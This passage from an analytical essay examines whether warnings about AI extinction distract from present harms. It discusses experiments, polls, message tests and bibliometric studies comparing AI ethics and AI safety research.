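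She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of disruption from Covid showed. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, and the world did recover from Covid. Marcus's question about how everybody would die is also harder to answer here than in stories about superintelligence, because nothing in her scenario hunts down the survivors. The weaker version of the hypothesis she mentions, in which the damage builds up to a catastrophe that humanity survives, is much easier to believe.

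If she is right, governments need two kinds of oversight. Decisive risk calls for central control of the most advanced AI, along the lines of nuclear weapons treaties. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of regulators that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

Kasirzadeh's theory gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about deepfakes and surveillance. It doesn't give them a reason to care about every present harm because, as she says herself, not all social risks have existential implications. A lending program that cheats a few thousand people, for example, is wrong even if it doesn't endanger civilisation.

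### Cooperation without a shared theory

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, think that describing the debate as two camps is a large part of the problem. They list more than a dozen questions on which people concerned about AI disagree, such as whether anyone can measure intelligence and whether companies should publish their models' code, and point out that many people's combinations of answers fit neither stereotype. They accept that there is a real underlying disagreement, mainly about how likely people are to build AI agents they can't control.

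Supporters of a broad meaning also object to all the usual labels. They argue that "ethics" is a misleading name for one side because longtermism is also an ethical view. Reserving "safety" for extinction, they say, implies that someone facing a biased police program is safe. They add that "alignment" can be a euphemism, as when people call a discriminatory credit score "misaligned".

Bristow and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, which is general enough for nearly everybody to accept, and a conception, which is a particular way of filling it in. Most people accept the concept of justice but disagree about what is just. Similarly, Gebru could share the concept of AI safety with Yudkowsky but reject his conception of it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the whole field to adopt the same conception, while Bristow and colleagues would be content with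 several, as long as people argue about them in good faith. They also advise people to act as "surprising validators", who publicly acknowledge when the other side is right.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. One neighbour may want a lower speed limit to protect her children and another because traffic keeps him awake, and the council can lower the limit without deciding whose reason is better. A researcher on bias and a researcher on superintelligence could support compulsory audits in the same way. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, similarly advised separating the assessment of particular risks from the politics of risk.

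One proposal is to speak of "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk", with accidents defined as in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The term covers accidents of any size, from a self-driving car crash or the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 to a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal. A sceptic could then support work on preventing accidents while doubting that the largest ones will happen. "Accident" also makes clear that nobody is predicting an evil machine, and it is closer to how engineers talk, since they speak of preventing car accidents rather than "car risk".

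The word "accident" has serious drawbacks, though. It suggests a mishap in a system that otherwise works, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom fear a system that pursues its objective perfectly. It doesn't cover terrorists who use AI on purpose. It also leaves out harms that a company knowingly accepts, which Raji and Dobbe wanted to include. Using the word would make it easier for the two camps to talk to each other, but it would exclude some of what each cares about most.

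### Different problems, different names

Yudkowsky thinks the effort to find a common term is misguided. He told the news site Semafor that stopping AI from killing everyone needs a different name from making banks' AI systems lend fairly, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently" (Albergotti (2024), *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). Anthony Aguirre, who ran the Future of Life Institute, also wanted people to be more precise, and said that those worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

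There are good reasons to distinguish unfair lending from extinction. A regulator can compare how a lending program treats similar applicants, order the bank to change it, and test it again a year later, but nobody could correct a mistake after extinction. Someone who learned about safety from lending programs might reasonably conclude that the way to make a product safe is to release it and correct its mistakes, which would be a terrible lesson to apply to a system that people might permanently lose control of.

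But people can use a broad term alongside precise ones. "Medicine" covers both broken legs and epidemics, though doctors treat them differently. Yudkowsky could accept the Safety Conception and call his own subject "extinction prevention". He would lose the exclusive use of "safety", a word that carries authority with governments and funders.

Yudkowsky told Semafor that most people who work on AI bias have been "very scornful of extinction risk", and he guessed that they were broadening the term to "kill anti-extinction efforts". That doesn't fit Kirk-Giannini, who has co-written papers arguing that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Häggström, who sympathises mainly with the safety side, found that calls for the other camp to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. His finding helps explain Yudkowsky's mistrust, but it isn't evidence of a plan to undermine work on extinction risk.

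Others worried about politics. In March 2024, a committee that advised the White House on AI held a panel discussion about what "AI safety" should include. One attendee told Semafor that a term covering both bioweapons and content moderation might come to mean "woke AI" to conservatives. Shortly before, Google's Gemini had generated images of America's founding fathers as Black, and advocates feared that such incidents would damage the whole safety movement. If that happened, measures against bioweapons could lose support too.

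Albergotti compared the broad definition to asking OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, to deal with discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well. This is a good argument for having several agencies but a weaker one for a narrow meaning of "safety", since OSHA deals with ladders and noise as well as explosions that could kill a whole workforce.

Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that AI safety had always had a broad meaning and that the British government had tried to narrow it in 2023. The history is more mixed than either side admits. Yampolskiy included existing failures when he introduced "AI safety engineering" in 2011, but the 2015 Cambridge announcement used "AI safety researchers" for people who worried about superintelligence.

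### Would catastrophe lose its priority?

One objection to a broad meaning of "AI safety" is that, whatever anyone's motives, it may divert money and attention from preventing extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than the alternatives, funders who judge projects on their merits will still choose it. They also suspect that such work won't have more merit than the alternatives, so people who fear for it have some reason to be nervous.

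Such projects are also very hard to judge on their merits. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects that cost the same. Correcting a biased program that decides which hospital patients doctors see first would save 500 lives. The other project would reduce the chance of extinction by somewhere between one in a billion and one in a million, which for the eight billion people now alive means between 8 and 8,000 lives on average. Which project is better depends on the size of that reduction, which nobody can measure. A committee that has to justify its decisions will be tempted to fund the hospital project because it can show that project's results. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that work on existing systems is easier to assess, and they count this in favour of the broad conception. But this advantage could also bias a broad field against the risks that are hardest to study.

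A funder could deal with this by keeping a separate budget for catastrophic risks. That would restore some of the automatic priority that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to remove, but it would make sense for anyone who accepts Price's principle and doubts that committees will apply it.

### Would ethics disappear into safety?

Many ethics researchers have the opposite worry, that their own work would be lost under a shared label. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that AI companies stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams. Albergotti reports that Google did something similar when it moved nine-tenths of its Responsible Innovation Team, which worked on AI ethics, to its trust and safety staff. Such a change could give ethics researchers more influence over products or leave them answering to managers with other priorities.

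Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of "superficial co-optation", in which people mention the other camp's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities. In their count, 2.7% of safety papers and 1.4% of ethics papers set the two fields' concerns side by side without really engaging with the other field's positions. The difference is a hint of co-optation, but the numbers are small, and a polite mention isn't necessarily cynical.

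Kasirzadeh supplied the best theory of how the two kinds of risk connect, but she and Gyevnár doubt that the communities should merge. They write that forcing a merger could weaken both, because separate groups can pursue separate lines of inquiry. They prefer to connect particular problems instead. The 59 papers that already do this well tend to deal with whose values an AI system should follow. About 30% of them discuss moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the papers that ignore the other field. None of them deals with making models robust against attack, a topic that Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider common ground.

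Researchers also disagree about what counts as good evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* reports a survey of 93 researchers from both traditions and neighbouring fields. Those with technical specialities tended to value research with human participants less and to collaborate less across disciplines. Interviews with affected people are well established in AI ethics, so a merged field that judged all work by technical standards might produce fewer of them. Human-computer interaction, which grew out of computer science, similarly often sidelined qualitative methods until researchers campaigned for them. Most respondents came through a conference that brings the two traditions together, so researchers who avoid such events may be even less open to the other side's methods.

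Roytburg and Miller want to unify the fields. They propose tests that a model can pass only if it both resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. They also want conferences to have review panels drawn from both sides, which would give ethics researchers a say in what counts as good work. Such panels might be hard to fill at first, because the two fields currently depend on a few dozen people to connect them. In the co-author network they studied, the best-connected 1% of researchers lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. Some of this concentration is normal, since the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

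## Does talk of extinction make people care less about present harms?

In 2023, critics of the extinction warnings often stated the distraction hypothesis as fact. Those who replied that people can worry about two things at once rarely offered evidence either. Researchers have since run experiments and surveys, and have counted web searches and grants. Most of their evidence concerns the general public, although the critics were at least as worried about newspapers, funders and governments.

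### The argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote the critics' argument out as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation;
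- it leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. AI executives have a prominent role in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives had a similar role in their own industries' policy and usually played down the dangers of their products. As for companies steering the discussion, Google's chief executive called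 biased and inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the effect on politicians, since California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

Their answer about investment is convincing, but the one about companies is weaker, because an apology for an embarrassing product doesn't show what a company would choose to talk about. They also sometimes treat a lack of evidence that talk of extinction has an effect as a reason to think it has none. A critic doesn't need to show all four effects, since any one of them could be enough to distract people. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he isn't a neutral judge.

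The second premise is easier to test. It assumes that attention is limited, so that more of it for extinction means less for bias or wrongful arrest. Swoboda and colleagues think this is often false, though they accept some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about present harms might work on removing prejudice from the training data, which someone worried about superintelligence might consider useless.

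### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online research. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

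Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about immediate risks, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant wouldn't affect the results.

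In the first experiment, participants then rated AI's *capability*, or how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In the second experiment they therefore asked separately about *likelihood*, the chance of the outcome within ten years, and *impact*, how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

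The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. P is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and 0.00 means less than 0.005. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. If all 69 were false, about three would still pass the usual 5% test by luck, so the researchers also calculated an adjusted P that allows for the number of tests.

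| What people rated | Scale | Study | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
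| Capability, immediate risks | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

People who read the headlines thought AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. If the distraction hypothesis were true of these readers, their ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, though only the increase in the first study's capability rating remained statistically significant after the adjustment.

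The exception is the second study's fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate risks. Its adjusted P of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual threshold, which is a poor reason to dismiss it, because a result at 0.051 is almost as strong as one at 0.049. The third study is a better reason. It had 60% more participants, each of whom rated every statement about immediate risks instead of just one, and the impact rating rose slightly. The published effect and P value imply a standard error of about 0.15, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly

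0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or −0.18 to +0.40.

The third study is therefore hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42, but it is consistent with a fall of a tenth of a point. The third study also included only Americans, while half the participants in the second were British. If extinction headlines affect British readers differently, the third study couldn't have detected the difference.

Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more careful claim than the one in their title. Participants in every group considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Extinction would be far worse than any amount of misinformation, so either a ten-point scale is too short for the comparison or many people weren't thinking of everyone dying when they answered.

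### From readers to editors

These experiments are evidence about the second premise of the distraction argument, that concern for one danger uses up concern for another. They don't test any of the four effects in the first premise, which are about investors, executives, companies and politicians.

Even for ordinary readers, the experiments measured the effect of seeing five headlines once. The control group had also lived through the news coverage of spring 2023, so the experiments compared people who had just read a few more warnings with people who hadn't. Years of such coverage might have a different effect. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for gender and political ideology, but people who sign up for online surveys may differ from the public in other ways.

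The ratings also don't require people to choose between harms. Someone can rate both misinformation and extinction nine out of ten, but time they spend campaigning against one is time they can't spend on the other. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their measures, but they judged the distraction hypothesis by the three ratings.

Talk of extinction could distract editors, funders and legislators from present harms even if it doesn't make readers care less about them. Suppose a newspaper has room for one story about AI on Monday, and the editor picks Hinton's latest warning over the story of a man whom police arrested because of a faulty face match. Readers may care as much about wrongful arrest as they did on Sunday, but they won't have heard about this case. Funders with fixed budgets and legislators with limited time face similar choices. Hoes and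 Gilardi's experiments can't detect this kind of distraction because the researchers chose what each participant would read.

### Weak messages

Warning people about extinction might also be a poor way to get them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the warnings most likely to make people sign a petition or contact their representative. The researchers believe the risk of extinction is real and want governments to act on it, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to be ineffective.

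In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. A simple way to score a message under this method is

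(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. They ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this happens because people tend to avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. The message test didn't check these explanations, because it compared whole messages and not the reasons for people's choices.

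The last-place ranking shows that warnings about extinction were less compelling than warnings about jobs, but not that they had no effect. Every question produced one winner and one loser, so some messages had to end up with negative scores even if all 18 were persuasive. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could lower the whole theme's score, as a line about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore" did for mental health.

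One catastrophic theme, weapons of mass destruction, did better than two present harms, inequality and mental health. This is awkward for critics who want public discussion to move from extinction to injustice, since Americans in this test found inequality a weak reason to act too.

Other research suggests that frightening messages can work. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, describes a study of 1,200 Americans in which fear and the credibility of the message did most to make people see AI as a risk. Convincing people that regulation would be effective seemed even more important for winning their support for it.

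Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message people found most compelling, so their results neither support nor undermine the hypothesis that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. To test that, they would have had to show some people such a warning and then measure how much they cared about jobs or children. A warning could persuade people without distracting them, which is roughly what Hoes and Gilardi found. It could also interest nobody and still take up time on the evening news that would otherwise have gone to a wrongful arrest. If anything, an unpersuasive warning is less likely to distract readers, because a warning they don't take seriously can't replace their other worries.

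Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the Statement on AI Risk and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a boy named Adam Raine. Bengio believes that publicity about extinction sped up regulation. If it did, it probably worked by persuading officials directly, since the search data show little sign that it got the public interested in regulation.

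### Combining the two

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripted messages about AI on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that starts with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moves on to the attack on Hugging Face and then to future catastrophes, and ends with proposed rules.

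The first version of the script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible to them.

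The firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding an explicit admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the Hugging Face story may not account for all of the improvement. Focus groups are also too small to represent the country. Still, the participants don't seem to have treated the two kinds of harm as competing concerns. In the first round they supported the six proposed policies, such as compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But Engagious had planned from the start to put present harms first, so these tests can't show what happens when extinction comes first, which is what critics worry about.

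### Polls in autumn 2026

By September 2026 Americans had been hearing warnings of extinction for more than three years. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

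According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten people in the same survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. At least 60% or so of the public must therefore consider both highly important. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*.

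In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. Voters who had to choose between economic disruption and loss of human control, a vaguer idea than extinction, leaned towards economic disruption as the greater worry, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. In a Chapman University survey described in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), Americans feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than they feared climate change. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found pessimism about jobs and inequality in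 a survey of 37 countries.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the distraction hypothesis, in which the warnings made people stop caring about everyday harms. They can't rule out a weaker version, because nobody knows how much people would have worried about jobs without the warnings. Jobs are also only one present harm, and none of these figures shows how much the public cares about biased lending or the people who label disturbing images, which are closer to the harms that concerned Gebru and her colleagues.

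Changes over time provide a slightly better test. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If fear of extinction displaced other concerns, liberals should have become less interested in AI's everyday harms, but there is no obvious sign that they did. In the AP-NORC survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the government to minimise AI's damage to the environment. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

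This comparison is rough, since not every Democrat is a liberal and Democrats cared more about the environment long before ChatGPT. Many of them may also distrust AI in general because they dislike President Trump's handling of it. To test displacement properly, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both kinds of harm every year.

Wording also affects the results. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that many people take a middle answer if a pollster offers one. In a recent Pew survey, 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. The proportions varied, but more people were negative than positive in all five surveys.

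A few members of the public share the critics' objection. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of people agreed with the Statement on AI Risk and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, its follow-up study of those who disagreed, found that 36% of them said other priorities mattered more, which is about 9% of the public. Many of them mentioned climate change, so the priority they had in mind was often unrelated to AI.

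### Searches, grants and a summit

Swoboda and colleagues also cite an analysis posted on an online forum in late 2023 by an AI governance researcher who felt closer to the existential-risk camp. The researcher looked for signs of distraction in public attention and funding, and compared Google searches before, during and after the burst of publicity that spring. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose afterwards, and interest in prominent critics such as Gebru and Bender held roughly steady. Several critics gained Twitter followers faster than before.

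Rising interest doesn't prove much on its own, because ChatGPT had made everything about AI more popular. If searches for algorithmic bias had risen by half but would have doubled without the extinction warnings, the critics would still be right. The analysis adjusted for general interest in AI to address this. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual fluctuation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Searches for Bender rose by 0.4, and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, by 0.3. The other ten effects were too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero.

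These estimates are reliable only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, and something probably did. For instance, a newspaper article about Hinton that quotes Bender in reply would lead readers to look up both. But if that happens often, talk of extinction brings the critics an audience they wouldn't otherwise have.

Funders didn't immediately abandon present harms either. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under its 2021 grant. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so the 2023 figures can't show what happened later.

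The same analysis found some evidence for the critics in the programme of the Bletchley Park summit. Three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. A summit's timetable is fixed, so here time for one subject did mean less for another. The organisers had said in advance that they didn't mean to play down bias or misinformation, and that existing international processes and national institutions were better places to deal with them.

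## Has AI research moved from ethics to safety?

Researchers have limited time, so talk of extinction could draw them away from studying present harms. If it has, the change should be visible in what they publish.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue that AI safety has grown from a niche into the dominant way of assessing AI, "overshadowing AI ethics". They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. They suspect that safety researchers do the same when they call a threat to everyone a catastrophe but call harm to Black people bias. They tested this by counting papers, and said in advance which results would contradict them.

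### Shares and numbers

Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three, including FAccT and AIES, cover ethics. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into ethics, safety, reliability and everything else. They then used a related model to remove papers in which ethics or safety was only a minor topic. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

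They report that ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout, while safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Most of safety's rise came late, from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024 and then 6.4% in 2025. Their counts give these shares:

| Period | Accepted papers | Ethics papers | Ethics share | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 318 | 4.6% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–24 | 42,184 | 2,695 | 6.4% | 866 | 2.1% |
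| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,213 | 6.0% | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The conferences themselves grew enormously, so a field could publish many more papers and still lose ground. The two effects multiply:

growth in a field's papers = growth in all accepted papers × growth in the field's share.

Ethics research grew somewhat faster than the conferences between 2020 and 2025, but far more slowly than safety research. The conferences grew by a factor of roughly 2.9, ethics papers by 3.8 and safety papers by 38. Ethics' share of all papers therefore rose by a factor of about 1.3, and safety's by about 13. If ethics had only kept its 2020 share, it would have had about 923 papers in 2025 instead of 1,213.

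Ethics does slightly worse if the comparison starts later. If it had kept its average share for 2021–24, it would have had about 1,288 papers in 2025, 75 more than it did. But safety's 38-fold growth is so large partly because it started from 34 papers. Between 2020 and 2025, the annual number of safety papers rose by 1,248 and the number of ethics papers by 895.

Safety overtook ethics in 2025, and its lead was larger at the seven conferences that don't specialise in ethics, where safety made up 6.4% of papers and ethics 4.2%. That 4.2% is close to the 2020–24 average for ethics at those conferences, which Silva and Oduro's totals imply was about 4.1%. They describe ethics as having fallen to 4.2%, so it must have been higher in some earlier year. The proportion of ethics papers that appeared at specialist ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25, so ethics researchers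 weren't moving to their own conferences either.

These counts depend on how language models classified the papers. Silva and Oduro had a model from another company repeat part of the work. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in the first pass 98% of the time. They agreed only 85% of the time on whether ethics or safety was more than a side note, and much of that agreement could have come from chance, because most papers passed that test. The totals could therefore be noticeably wrong, but errors of this kind wouldn't produce a 13-fold rise if the true number had stayed flat.

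### What counts as safety

The definition of safety matters more than the errors. Silva and Oduro count a paper as safety if it is about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because it matches the dangers that trigger action under AI companies' frontier safety frameworks. If they had used the Safety Conception that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, nearly all the ethics papers would have counted as safety too, and they could not have compared the two groups.

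Roytburg and Miller divided safety from ethics differently. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. After a language model removed irrelevant papers, 6,442 remained. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. In their count, the two fields were almost the same size over the six years, whereas Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as much ethics research as safety research.

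Silva and Oduro traced the difference by comparing how the two studies classified 4,317 papers that appear in both. They agreed with Roytburg and Miller on 81% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had classified as ethics, but on only 27% of those classified as safety. Silva and Oduro had put 31% of those safety papers under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. For instance, Roytburg and Miller's standard counts a method that helps an image classifier handle blurred photographs as safety research, while Silva and Oduro's counts it as reliability research.

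The choice affects the trend as well as the totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, used keywords to count papers at six conferences. Between 2023 and 2025, papers on "security and safety" rose from 276 to 641 and papers on "fairness and bias" rose from 212 to 462, so both slightly more than doubled. Over the same two years, the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's narrower category rose eightfold. The Stanford count also leaves out language processing conferences, but most of the surge appears to have been in research on large language models rather than in safety research of every kind.

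In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a broad definition of safety to argue that safety research was never mainly about extinction. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and cut almost 2,800 results down to 383. They sorted these papers into eight groups by the danger each addressed. The largest group was about noisy data and outliers, such as mislabelled pictures that mislead a classifier. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included work on systems that resist correction and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

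Their search terms included every word beginning with "robust", so they were bound to find a lot of work on robustness. They did require each paper to state a need for safe AI, which excluded some that only used the same vocabulary. But they left out online forums and most preprints, where people who worry about extinction publish much of their work. Their search also ended on 1 November 2023, just before the surge that Silva and Oduro found. Their review is good evidence that many engineers were working on ordinary failures and calling it safety, but it provides little evidence about what newcomers to the field have done since.

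### What safety researchers study

Even on the narrow definition, few of the papers are directly about catastrophe. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study, 761 are about interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Another 422 are about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and 398 are about training models to behave as intended. Only 28 are mainly about controlling hostile systems, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Companies and institutes often publish such work on their own websites, which the study didn't cover, so 28 is an undercount. Still, a researcher who joined the field through these conferences was much more likely to work on jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a chatbot's safeguards, than on human extinction.

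Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how ideal rational agents would behave, is the oldest kind of work on superintelligence, and it has stagnated. There were six papers on it in 2020 and seven or eight in 2025. Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared" as it went from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, but its share fell because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282.

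Less ethics research than the total suggests is about the harms its best-known advocates describe. Privacy accounts for 949 of the 4,226 ethics papers, and for almost half of the ethics papers at two of the big machine-learning conferences. Over six years, only 58 papers were mainly about labour and the people who label data, although Gebru and her colleagues had put the exploitation of workers first in their list of harms. Only 27 were mainly about surveillance and policing. The study leaves out journals, where sociologists and lawyers are more likely to publish, but research on labour was already rare at these conferences before safety research grew, so that growth can't have displaced much of it.

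### Which findings survive a change of definition

Silva and Oduro's most quoted comparison will probably be that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics papers. Much of this gap follows from their definitions. They define ethics as research on harm to people and groups, so it is unsurprising that most ethics papers mention such harm. They also told the model not to count catastrophic risk as harm to people unless the abstract mentioned some other harm. An abstract about preventing AI from helping to start an epidemic could therefore be counted as not mentioning harm to people, even though the research aims to prevent deaths.

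The same problem affects their finding that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities. Under their rules, a study of racial bias in a language model normally counts as ethics. The finding therefore depends on which papers were labelled as safety, although they list it among the measures that don't depend on labelling. It is still a little surprising, because one category of safety research, tests for harmful or untrustworthy output, explicitly includes biased output, and none of its 91 papers treats race as a substantial topic.

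Two other results are more reliable. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers in which race was a substantial or central topic. They recorded the vocabulary each abstract used for the harm, regardless of the paper's category, and only three used the language of safety. Of the 254 papers, 139 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers. Where a paper appeared is a matter of record, but the 254 papers were identified by the model, which was used to check for race only in papers it had already classed as ethics or safety.

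Whether a problem is called "ethics" or "safety" matters most when a safety measure causes the harm. Several papers found that toxic-language filters and training meant to make models better behaved work badly for people who write in African American English. An engineer who installs such a filter to make a chatbot safe may make it worse for these users. The researchers described this as an ethics problem, so an engineer who reads only about safety could easily miss it.

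The two fields also differ greatly in the evidence they use. About 94% of safety papers rely on automatic scores, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Only 1.1% of safety papers include a study with people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, and 0.4% include an audit, compared with 4.9%. These figures depend on which papers count as safety, but the definition allows safety researchers to study how people use a model. For example, a study with teenagers would reveal more than a benchmark about whether a chatbot's safeguards protect a frightened teenager.

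Silva and Oduro are right that research on race stayed outside safety, but it grew at the conferences as safety research grew too. Ethics papers with race as a main topic rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from about 0.24% to 0.34% of all accepted papers.

### Two communities

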